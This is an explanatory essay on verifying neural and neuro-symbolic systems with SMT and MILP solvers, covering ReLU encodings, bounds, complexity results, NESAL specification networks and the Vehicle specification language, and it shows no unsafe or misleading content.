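# Verifying neuro-symbolic systems with SMT and MILP, and what these methods can say about probability

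## Neural network verification as constraint solving

A neuro-symbolic system combines one or more neural networks with rules, program code or logical inference. The networks typically handle perception by turning an image or a sensor reading into a handful of symbols, which the symbolic part then uses in its computations. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) gives a driving example in which two networks receive the same dashcam image. An object detector outputs whether there is a red light and whether a car is in front, and an action selector outputs "accelerate" or "brake". Two rules connect these outputs. A red light or a car in front implies braking, and at any moment the vehicle either accelerates or brakes, but not both.

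Formal verification of a neuro-symbolic system means proving that a stated property holds for every input in some set, usually an infinite one, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Much of the work in this field translates the property into constraints and passes them to a solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver does the same for a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Among methods for neuro-symbolic systems, NESAL and Vehicle use SMT solvers, and VenMAS uses a MILP solver. Manginas and colleagues, whose own method handles systems that reason with probabilities, write that probabilistic reasoning is "beyond the reach" of all three. Whether they are right depends on what the constraints can express.

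### Networks, logits and probabilities

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result, z. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a layer turns a vector v into ReLU(Wv + b), where training has fixed the matrix W and the vector b. A neuron is active when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive otherwise, in which case it outputs 0. Both outputs are linear functions of z, so the network is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into finitely many regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input.

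The last layer of a classifier usually has no ReLU. It produces one raw score per class, and these scores s₁, …, sₙ are the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Softmax converts logits of 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. A single yes-or-no output, such as "red light", usually uses the sigmoid instead, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

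Softmax preserves order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and a verifier can omit softmax if it only checks which class wins. This avoids exponentials, which linear constraints cannot express exactly. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, notes that engineers often remove softmax before deployment. Albarghouthi's (2021) textbook, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, covers the sigmoid's curve with boxes. For an input between 0 and 1, the constraints allow any output between 0.5 and 0.73. Proofs remain valid because the true value always lies inside the box, but a counterexample may be spurious because the solver can pick an output that the sigmoid does not produce for that input. Finer boxes reduce this error but do not eliminate it. A verifier cannot omit softmax when the symbolic part computes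 with the probabilities themselves, as in weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all truth assignments that make a rule true.

### Robustness and the search for a counterexample

Nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so verification of networks settles for partial properties. The most studied one is local robustness: small changes to one particular input x leave the predicted class unchanged. For a network f that returns a class, and a permitted change ε,

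for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: f(x′) = f(x).

If k is the class of x, the logit sₖ(x′) must exceed sᵢ(x′) for every other class i and every x′ in the region. When distance is measured as the largest change to any single pixel, the linear inequalities −ε ≤ x′ⱼ − xⱼ ≤ ε for each pixel j define the region.

The region contains infinitely many images, so a verifier cannot run the network on each one. Instead, it searches for a counterexample, which is an x′ inside the region for which some other logit is at least as large as sₖ. If the solver finds such an x′, the property is false and the x′ is an adversarial example that an engineer can inspect. If the solver establishes that the constraints have no solution, the property is proved. The same method works for any property of the form "if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q". The solver receives P, the network's equations and the negation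 of Q. Albarghouthi illustrates this with a network that returns its input. The claim that every x within 0.1 of 1 gives an output of at least 1 is refuted by x = 0.99. If the claim were "at least 0.9" instead, the solver would find no counterexample, which would prove the claim.

### One neuron in three encodings

The input region and the weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special handling. A single ReLU is enough to show how the encodings differ. Let y = max(0, z), with z between −1 and 2.

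For an SMT solver, two implications describe the neuron exactly:

(z > 0 ⇒ y = z) and (z ≤ 0 ⇒ y = 0)

The solver first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and finds a combination of truth values that satisfies the logic. A procedure for linear arithmetic then checks whether any actual numbers fit that combination. If none do, the solver records the conflict and looks for a different combination, without ever trying the same one again.

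A MILP solver has no "if". The standard remedy adds a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ 2a,  y ≤ z + (1 − a),  a ∈ {0, 1}

Setting a = 1 turns the last inequality into y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. The constraint y ≤ 2a becomes y ≤ 2, which already holds because z never exceeds 2. Setting a = 0 forces y = 0, and the last inequality becomes y ≤ z + 1, which already holds because z never falls below −1. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) gives the general constraints for z between l and u as y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a). This is called a big-M encoding, after the constant M that is large enough to make an inequality redundant. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) notes that it remains popular for its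 simplicity, although researchers have proposed several alternatives.

The third encoding gives up exactness and drops the binary variable. Ehlers bounds the neuron by three linear inequalities, y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). For this neuron the last of them reads

y ≤ 2(z + 1)/3.

The permitted points fill the triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2) on a plot of y against z, while the true function runs along its two lower edges. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 2/3. The same error appears if one keeps the big-M constraints but lets a take fractional values. At z = 0 these constraints become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ 1 − a, so a = 1/3 permits y = 2/3. Fixing a at 0 or 1 removes the error, because the first constraint gives y ≤ 0 when a = 0 and the second does when a = 1. MILP solvers use this by first solving the relaxed problem, an ordinary linear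 program that can be solved quickly. When its solution depends on a fractional a, they branch into one problem with a = 0 and another with a = 1.

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation for a neuron whose input is a single variable, but it is looser than necessary for a neuron that sums several inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true output is 0, which is also the only value allowed by the tightest convex relaxation over the two inputs, but the relaxed big-M constraints allow 0.25.

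The choice between SMT and MILP has little effect on what one can say about a ReLU network, since both exact encodings describe the same function. Albarghouthi treats the two problems as equivalent but prefers SMT because its solvers can combine linear arithmetic with theories of strings, arrays or machine integers, which helps when the network is embedded in other code.

### Where the bounds come from

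Looser constants than the −1 and 2 used above make the problem harder to solve. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) uses a single "sufficiently large" M for every neuron. With M = 2 on both sides, the relaxed constraints for the example neuron allow y = 1 at z = 0, where the separate bounds allowed 2/3. With M = 100, they allow y = 50. The encoding is still exact once a is 0 or 1, but the relaxed problems are too loose to help the solver much, so it has to branch far more often.

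A very large M also causes numerical errors, because solvers compute with rounded numbers and accept a binary variable that is only close to 0 or 1. *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a manual page for the widely used MILP solver Gurobi, gives the example x ≤ 10⁶·a, where a is binary. The solver's default tolerance counts a = 0.0000099999 as 0, which permits x = 9.999 when the constraint should force x to 0. Lowering the constant to 10³ reduces the largest x permitted this way to about 0.01.

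An indicator constraint states an implication directly, such as "if a = 0, then y ≤ 0", so the modeller doesn't have to choose M by hand. In *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, Fischetti and Jo (2017) split the weighted sum into positive and negative parts and use two indicators to force one of them to zero. Bounds still matter. As Fischetti and Jo explain, the solver either converts the indicators into big-M inequalities, using whatever finite bounds it can work out, or handles them during the search. Gurobi describes indicators as possibly more accurate than big-M constraints but often slower.

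Interval arithmetic is the way to compute bounds that takes the least computation. If z = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1, then z lies between −1 and 2, and y = max(0, z) lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are used to compute bounds for the next layer, and so on to the output. The results can be loose because interval arithmetic ignores how neurons depend on one another. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x. If x is between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the sum between 0 and 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never positive together. Interval arithmetic therefore cannot prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, even though this is true. The triangle relaxation can prove it, because it bounds the two terms from above by (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1.

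Good bounds can also remove binary variables. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout the region, and if u ≤ 0, it is inactive throughout. Such a neuron is stable, and one linear equation describes it, so only unstable neurons need a binary variable.

Tighter bounds can greatly increase the number of searches a solver finishes in time. Fischetti and Jo searched for adversarial examples against small classifiers of handwritten digits, with five minutes per search. For a network with 54 ReLUs, the solver finished 24% of the searches with its own bounds and 98% after they had tightened the bounds neuron by neuron. For a network with 70 ReLUs, the figures were 7% and 67%. Network size alone is a poor guide to whether a solver can handle a network, since Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. They allowed only small changes to the images, often on networks trained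 to withstand such changes, so a large fraction of the neurons were stable. Fischetti and Jo let every pixel change without limit, so few neurons were stable. In one test by Tjeng and colleagues, computing the bounds over all valid images instead of the small region raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

### Soundness, completeness and the cost of exactness

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it answers every query in its class with a proof or a counterexample. Verifiers that use the SMT or big-M encoding of a ReLU network are both. Interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation, used alone, are sound but incomplete. They cover every output the network can produce and some that it cannot, so a proof is valid, but a failure to prove a property doesn't show that it is false. The difference is smaller in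 practice because a complete verifier can run out of time before it finds an answer.

These guarantees hold for exact real arithmetic, but deployed networks and most solvers use floating-point numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti warn that rounding can make an unsafe output look unreachable. They added small slack terms between layers so the solver would also accept near-solutions as potential counterexamples. Albarghouthi cites research showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust at the bit level.

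Exact verification is hard because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and no encoding removes this difficulty. Once a combination is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which is easy to solve, so the hard part is finding the right combination. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified airborne collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, too many for a solver to try every combination. Its algorithm lets neurons temporarily violate the ReLU equation during the search and splits a neuron into its two cases only when attempts to repair the violation fail. Many neurons never needed splitting, and the paper proved several properties, including that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

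Katz and colleagues also stated that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, as a neural network. In 3-SAT, one must find truth values that satisfy a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables. A ReLU can compute "or": 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − r) is 1 if at least one of p, q and r is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. All clauses hold when their outputs add up to the number of clauses. Because a network accepts any real number, the inputs must also be restricted to 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange do this by attaching to each input x the small network max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, whose output is zero only when x is 0 or 1,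 and requiring that output to be zero. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the whole network can reach the required outputs could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

Restricting the architecture does little to make verification easier. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard with a single layer of ReLUs. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, prove it NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide with one input between 0 and 1. Width one is easy, and widths two and three remain open. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, as the number of inputs grows, simple enumeration is essentially the best possible method. These are worst-case results, so a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange also prove, as a corollary, that the problem takes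 only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs is bounded. Only unstable neurons count towards that bound, because stable ones behave linearly.

Tool builders have responded by computing bounds faster and improving branching. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares current verifiers on speed and scale. Marabou, the SMT-based verifier that NESAL's tool and Vehicle both use, is one of many options.

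### Properties beyond robustness

Robustness is popular largely because it can be stated without any knowledge of the task. That is also why proving it establishes so little. A network that answers "brake" to every image is perfectly robust. A proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one chosen image, and it shows only that the answer stays the same there, which is valuable only if the answer was right. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced NESAL, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) instead seek a proof that a car slows down whenever a stop sign appears in front of it. Stating this property as constraints on pixels would require describing the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign, and anyone who could do that would not need a neural network to find stop signs.

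One way past this obstacle is to specify relations between several networks. In the driving example, the property "if the detector reports a red light, the selector brakes" can be stated without referring to pixels. The solver receives the equations of both networks, with a shared image as input, and searches for an image on which the first outputs "red light" and the second outputs "accelerate". Albarghouthi gives another example, in which an engineer replaces a network with a smaller one and wants the two to agree on a set of inputs. The ReLU encodings carry over unchanged, but the solver must now handle the neurons of both networks.

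Other properties concern a program that calls a network. The program usually scales the sensor readings before passing them to the network, then compares the outputs with thresholds. A mistake in either step can make a vehicle accelerate at a red light even if every theorem about the network is true, so the proof has to cover the program too.

Properties of behaviour over time are harder still to verify. Lomuscio and Maganti verified a network that balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right at each step. They proved that when the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees to the right and the cart is near the centre and almost at rest, the network's score for pushing right is at least 100 points higher than its score for pushing left. This proof covers a single decision. Whether the pole is still upright after a hundred decisions also depends on how the cart and pole move between them,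 so verifying that requires a model of how each push changes the network's next input.

Such a model must also include events the controller cannot control, such as a gust of wind or another driver's choice. A nondeterministic model allows several outcomes without assigning them probabilities, so a proof of safety must hold for all of them. A probabilistic model assigns each outcome a probability, so one can also ask how likely a failure is.

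## Specifications that contain neural networks (NESAL)

Suppose a network f takes a camera image and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and we want to verify that the car slows down when a stop sign comes into view. Slowing down is easy to write as a constraint because "decelerate" is one of f's outputs. The presence of a stop sign is hard to describe in pixels, so Xie and colleagues replace that condition with a second network, g, whose only task is to detect stop signs. They call g a specification network. The property becomes "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate" for every image x, which a solver can handle because both conditions refer to network outputs.

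The Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL) is a notation for properties that contain neural networks, and the Neuro-Symbolic Verifier (NSV) checks them. The symbolic part is in the property, and the network f is ordinary, with no rules or program code around it. Xie and colleagues expect that the idea could extend to software and hardware.

### The form of a property

NESAL borrows its form from Hoare logic, a notation for software proofs in which {P} program {Q} means that Q holds after the program runs if P held before. A NESAL property reads

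{pre(x₁, …, xₘ)}  y₁ ← h₁(x₁) ∧ … ∧ yₘ ← hₘ(xₘ)  {post(x₁, …, xₘ, y₁, …, yₘ)}

The precondition constrains the inputs. Each assignment in the middle runs one network, either f or a specification network, and stores its output. The postcondition relates inputs and outputs, and the property holds if it is true for all inputs that satisfy the precondition. The stop-sign property is

{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes ⇒ y₁ = decelerate}

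Each assignment has its own input vector, so the precondition x₁ = x₂ ensures that both networks receive the same image. A specification can also use the same network twice. For local robustness, it applies f to a fixed image and a slightly changed one, and the postcondition requires both to get the same class. For fairness, it applies f to two people who differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex.

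Both conditions are formulas without quantifiers, made of numerical comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not". The language cannot attach a probability to an input. A single input that violates the postcondition refutes the property, however rare it is in practice.

### From the property to a solver query

The translation gives each neuron v a variable Xᵥ for its output and an auxiliary variable Yᵥ for its weighted sum. One equation defines Yᵥ from the previous layer's variables, and the two implications that encode a ReLU link Xᵥ to Yᵥ. Joining these formulas for all neurons with "and" gives a formula F for the whole network f. Once the input variables have values, F is satisfied only if the other variables take the values that the network computes. The specification network gets its own variables and formula G, which is joined to F with "and".

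The whole property is then the implication (pre ∧ F ∧ G) ⇒ post. The solver receives its negation:

pre ∧ F ∧ G ∧ ¬post

For the stop-sign property, a solution to the negation is an image on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". The property holds exactly when the negation is unsatisfiable. Theorem 1 in the extended version of the paper by Xie and colleagues has "satisfiable" where it should have "unsatisfiable", but the paper's background section gives the correct condition.

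As a toy example, suppose that an image is a single number x between 0 and 1, which measures how red it is. The specification network g has one neuron, a = max(0, x − 0.6), and outputs "yes" if a > 0. The network f also has one neuron, b = max(0, x − 0.5), and brakes if b ≥ 0.2. The solver looks for an x between 0 and 1 with a > 0 and b < 0.2. It can return x = 0.65, where a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, so the property is false. If g's neuron were a = max(0, x − 0.8) instead, a "yes" would require x > 0.8, so b would be above 0.3. The solver would then find no solution, which would prove the property.

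Negating the implication negates only the postcondition and leaves F and G unchanged. Specialised solvers such as Marabou depend on this because they can handle the constraint that one value is the ReLU of another, but not its negation. General SMT solvers such as Z3 also work. Xie and colleagues built NSV by modifying Marabou, whose standard version did not accept several networks in one query. They extended its input language, added a record of which network each variable belongs to, and changed the output so that a counterexample can include inputs to several networks. They did not have to change the core of the solver substantially.

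### What NSV proved and refuted

The experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST and images of the first ten of the 43 kinds of sign in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Xie and colleagues tested three properties.

- P1: if g detects class c in the image, f outputs c. Here g is a detector for that one class.
- P2: if the image resembles the training data and f outputs c, then f's "confidence" in c exceeds a threshold δ. Here g is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.
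- P3: the outputs of f and g, two networks with the same inputs and outputs, differ by at most ε.

They repeated every experiment with five sets of networks, varied ε from 0.05 to 0.14 and δ from 1 to 20, and stopped each run after 1,800 seconds. This produced 2,200 tasks, of which 2,000 concerned P2.

| Property and images | Image size | ReLUs in f | ReLUs in g | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
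| P1, digits | 28 × 28 | 30 | 30 | 50 | refuted, with one timeout |
| P2, digits | 14 × 14 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | refuted |
| P3, digits | 28 × 28 | 60 | 60 | 50 | refuted |
| P1, traffic signs | 16 × 16 | 36 | 15 | 50 | proved |
| P2, traffic signs | 16 × 16 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | refuted |
| P3, traffic signs | 16 × 16 | 105 | 105 | 50 | refuted |

The only property that NSV proved was P1 on traffic signs, and those proofs are probably vacuous. In the conference version of the paper, Xie and colleagues write that they believe the low resolution of the images kept g from detecting its class. If g never outputs 1, the statement "if g outputs 1, then f outputs c" is true whatever f does. The extended version mentions the low resolution but not the vacuity, so someone who read only that version would think the result showed that f worked.

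The refutations are less surprising, because Xie and colleagues took no steps during training to make the networks satisfy the properties, and all three properties have the precondition "true", which admits every possible input. Training makes f and g agree only on images like those in the training set, so they may differ on random noise. One such image on which they differ is enough to refute P1 or P3.

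These results are also weak evidence about speed, because a solver can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof has to exclude every input. Xie and colleagues say they wanted to show that an existing solver can check properties that involve several networks, not to measure speed or scale. The experiments show that it can for networks of this size.

### The "confidence" in P2 is a linear score

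P2 is the closest that the experiments come to a statement about probability. For a network with n outputs, its confidence in class i is

conf = (n·yᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ yⱼ) / n

This is the output for class i minus the sum of the other outputs divided by n. The formula is linear, so Marabou can handle it, but the result isn't a probability. It can exceed 1, and the thresholds in the experiments go up to 20.

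A high score also does not imply a high probability. In a network with ten outputs, if one output is 5 and the rest are 0, the score is 5 and softmax gives that class a probability of 0.94. If one output is slightly above 201 and the other nine are exactly 201, the score is about 20.1, which passes the strictest threshold in the experiments, but softmax gives that class a probability of about 0.1. This is possible because adding the same number to every output changes the score but not the softmax probabilities. A proof of P2 would therefore not put a useful lower limit on the probability that f assigns to its answer.

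P2 also leaves out correctness. Xie and colleagues describe it in words as the property that f classifies realistic inputs correctly with high confidence. But in the formula, "f outputs c" is a premise, and nothing requires the image to belong to class c, so a network that gives every 3 a very high score for "8" could satisfy P2.

### Restricting the search to realistic inputs

P2 uses an autoencoder to keep the solver from choosing images that are just noise. The autoencoder passes the image through a narrow layer, here ten neurons for 196 or 256 pixels, and then tries to reconstruct it. It is usually assumed to reconstruct images well if they resemble its training data and badly otherwise. Under P2, an image is realistic if every reconstructed pixel is within ε of the original, which takes two linear inequalities per pixel.

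To test the effect of this restriction, Xie and colleagues removed it and ran the original Marabou on the digit networks. The counterexamples were often random noise, and the researchers found none that looked close to a digit from the dataset. The two counterexamples they print for the version with the autoencoder look far more like digits. This is a real benefit, because an engineer can learn more from a badly scored digit than from badly scored noise. But the evidence is thin, since it consists of a few selected pictures with no measure of how realistic the counterexamples were overall.

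There are good reasons to doubt that an autoencoder can mark the boundary of realistic inputs. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct points far from all their training data. In the simplest example, every training point lies on the diagonal of a plane, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2). An autoencoder with a single hidden ReLU learns to reconstruct the diagonal, and then reconstructs (1000, 1000) just as well. Bouman and Heskes report similar failures on more complex synthetic data and on real images. Such points may be rare among the inputs a system receives in practice, but a solver can return any point that satisfies its constraints. Bouman and Heskes warn that an attacker could exploit these regions, and a solver's search for a counterexample resembles such an attack.

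The threshold ε on reconstruction error has no probabilistic meaning either. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs in reinforcement learning, cautions against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal. If ε is set to 0.05, the share of realistic images that meet the threshold is still unknown.

*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024), which shares an author with NESAL, addresses this problem by replacing the autoencoder with a flow model, an invertible network that turns random numbers from a simple distribution into realistic data. A typical layer splits its input into two parts, u and w, and outputs u and w + m(u), where m is a small ReLU network. Subtracting m(u) recovers w, so the layer is invertible. It also preserves volume, so the most probable regions of the simple distribution correspond to the most probable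 regions of the modelled data. With a suitable simple distribution, the most probable 1% of the data corresponds to all points z with |z₁| + … + |z_d| ≤ r, for some r. Linear constraints can describe this set, and the flow model is piecewise linear, so the solver can search the set for a z that the flow model maps to an input on which the classifier violates the property.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this on 10-by-10-pixel images of digits, with the same linear confidence score as in P2. The counterexamples were noise until they added the flow model, which made them resemble digits. They also timed proofs of true properties, because the solver can stop early on a false one. Marabou was up to 70 times slower than ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, although both took only seconds on classifiers of up to 15 layers. The gap was wider on larger input regions. Marabou reached its 200-second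 limit on one that ERAN handled in 20 milliseconds.

The flow model did not fully solve the problem of unrealistic inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that solvers tend to return extreme points of the permitted set, and that these often produce unrealistic images even when the set is supposed to contain the most typical 1%. In a space with many dimensions, the corners of such a set lie far from its centre and hold very little probability. A different simple distribution reduced the effect, but Abu Zaid and colleagues still describe calibration as an open challenge. The 1% is also calculated from the flow model, which may differ from the true distribution of images. It only determines which inputs the solver considers, and likely and unlikely images within the set count equally, so the answer is still yes or no and gives no probability of failure.

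*VeriFlow* is one of several attempts to build a model of the data into verification. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes an earlier method, distribution-based falsification and verification, which uses a model of the environment to focus on meaningful inputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models to represent real-world changes and extends the approach to activation functions that are not piecewise linear.

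### How errors in the specification network affect a proof

The solver's only definition of "stop sign" is g's output, so g's mistakes become mistakes in the specification. Their effect depends on whether g misses a stop sign or detects one that isn't there.

If g outputs "yes" for an image without a stop sign, the property requires f to brake, so an f that correctly drives on will fail verification. Someone then has to examine the counterexample to decide which network was wrong. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* makes the same point about generative models and treats it as an advantage, since a counterexample caused by the generative model can show where that model needs more training data.

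A missed stop sign is more dangerous because it produces no counterexample. The property doesn't constrain f on images where g outputs "no", so the proof doesn't cover that sign. In the toy example, changing g's constant from 0.6 to 0.8 turned a refuted property into a proved one without any change to f. With a constant of 1.2, g could never output "yes", and even an f that always accelerates would pass. This probably happened with the traffic signs. A second query, asking the solver for any input on which g outputs 1, could have detected it. But g could pass that check by outputting 1 on noise while still missing every real sign.

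A proof can still be useful if someone measures how often g misses. Suppose NSV has proved the stop-sign property for all images, and g misses 2% of the stop signs a car meets on the road. On the other 98%, g outputs "yes" and the proof guarantees that f brakes, so f fails on at most 2% of stop signs. The proof covers all images, but the 2% is an estimate from a statistical test of g and applies only to roads like those in the test. An engineer with the labelled images for that test could also run f on them directly, so the proof is mainly useful when many developers use the same well-tested g for different networks.

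Xie and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain specification networks. Researchers and companies could publish them in repositories, as they already do with datasets. Regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them as references. An engineer can also train one, but Xie and colleagues consider it crucial to use different training data from f's, and preferably a different architecture. Otherwise both networks might overlook the same snow-covered signs, and the proof would succeed despite the error. Separate training makes such shared errors less likely but does not show how many remain. It may also make proofs harder to obtain, because independently trained networks disagree on more inputs. A regulator could decide which network serves as the reference, but somebody would still have to test that network.

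A commentary by appliedAI, a German AI institute, describes defining, training and verifying reference networks as a challenge in its own right. It adds that the formula grows linearly with the size of the networks, and that solvers could handle only rather small networks. This limits the quality of g as well as the size of f, since the query contains both. A detector small enough for the solver may be too crude to recognise the concept, as the traffic-sign experiment suggests. The commentary also raises the possibility of training the reference network jointly with f, which would give up the independence that Xie and colleagues recommend.

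NESAL could combine a detector and an autoencoder in one property, which would require that f brakes if the image is realistic and g detects a stop sign. This would address the noise that refuted P1, but it would add a third network to the query and a second source of error to the specification. None of the three tested properties combines a detector and an autoencoder.

### Other ways to write the specification

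Later work has looked for specifications that depend less on a separately trained detector, or whose errors are easier to measure. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) still use a learned reference, CLIP, which is a large model trained on images and their captions. One of their properties is that whenever a classifier outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" is more strongly present than "ears". Encoding all of CLIP would be impractical, so they fit a linear map from the classifier's internal representation of an image to CLIP's representation. They then verify only the classifier's last layer, which is linear, and each query takes at most a few seconds, but the proofs cover ranges of internal values instead of images.

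Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are sound only relative to this reading of the concepts. They measure how good the reading is by counting, for each class, how often the expected comparisons hold on test images, and they attempt proofs only for comparisons that hold on more than 95% of the training images. Some errors remain. In one case, CLIP recognises an aeroplane, but the linear map turns the classifier's representation of the same picture into one that CLIP classifies as a ship. The NESAL paper reports no comparable check of the specification networks in its experiments. Mangal and colleagues also describe the exact mathematical representation of realistic inputs as an unsolved problem.

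If a concept has a mathematical definition, its specification network can be built by hand instead of trained. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) builds such networks from ReLUs. A ReLU can compute the larger of two numbers, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, and similar formulas give minima and absolute values. To check that an output never rises when a certain input rises, one small network puts two values of that input in order and another subtracts the two resulting outputs. The property holds if the difference never has the wrong sign. These networks are exact, so they add no learned errors. The paper covers robustness, fairness and limits on how fast an output can change, but it reports no experiments, and its method can't specify concepts that lack a mathematical definition, such as a stop sign.

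*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) takes the specification from f, the network under test. Images of one class tend to switch the same neurons on and off, and the verifier tries to prove that f assigns that class to every input with the same pattern. On MNIST, the patterns cover 84% of the data while still allowing proofs over large regions. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that involve as few neurons as possible, because these can cover more unseen inputs. Both methods avoid relying on a second network that could be wrong, but they also lack a standard independent of f. If f has learned to treat some other red sign as a stop sign, its activation pattern for stop signs may include that mistake.

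*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) argues that activation patterns do not carry over from one network to another. Its tool, SpecTRA, derives specifications from reference algorithms for networks used in computer systems. Engineers can compare those specifications with what they know about the task. This approach works where a trusted algorithm exists. Nobody had such an algorithm for recognising stop signs, so Xie and colleagues used a specification network.

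## Programs that call neural networks (Vehicle)

NESAL does not cover the program code around a network. That code rescales the inputs, so the network never receives the metres and seconds in which engineers want to state requirements. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) presents a specification language and compiler of the same name for programs that call neural networks. An engineer writes one specification of what the network must do, and Vehicle translates it into a training objective, queries for Marabou, and code for an interactive theorem prover, software that checks a proof as a person builds it.

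### Splitting the proof into three lemmas

Daggitt and colleagues write the complete program as s(u ∘ f ∘ e), where u ∘ f ∘ e applies e, then f, then u. The symbolic program s uses this combined function, which takes quantities people understand, such as positions in metres, and returns a result, such as a change in velocity. These quantities form the problem space. The embedding function e converts them into the normalised numbers that the network f takes as input, and the unembedding function u converts the network's output back into a meaningful result.

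The goal is a property Ψ of the whole program, for example that a car stays on the road. Two intermediate properties lead to it. Φ is a requirement on u ∘ f ∘ e, stated in the problem space, and Ξ is a requirement on f alone, stated in normalised numbers. The proof then has three parts:

- System lemma: for every function h, Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h))
- Embedding lemma: for every network g, Ξ(g) ⇒ Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
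- Network lemma: Ξ(f)

If f satisfies Ξ, then u ∘ f ∘ e satisfies Φ, and so the program satisfies Ψ. Only the network lemma depends on the trained network, so an engineer who retrains f has to prove that lemma again but can keep the other two.

### The embedding gap

Interactive provers suit the system lemma, because people have used them for decades to prove properties of conventional software, but they work poorly for the network lemma. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside such a prover had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers had handled networks with up to millions of neurons.

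Network verifiers and interactive provers are both poorly suited to the embedding lemma. A network verifier accepts constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, but it cannot reason about arbitrary code in e and u, or about the discrete values that the problem space may contain. In an interactive prover, the user would have to write Ξ by hand and reason about it, and Ξ can involve tens of thousands of inputs that mean nothing to a human reader. Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for this step the embedding gap.

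Engineers usually handle the gap by writing the specification three times, for the training software, the verifier and the prover, and then judging informally that the versions agree. If one version divides a reading by 8 and another divides it by 10, both proofs can be valid but impossible to combine. With Vehicle, the engineer writes only Φ, e and u, and the compiler derives Ξ.

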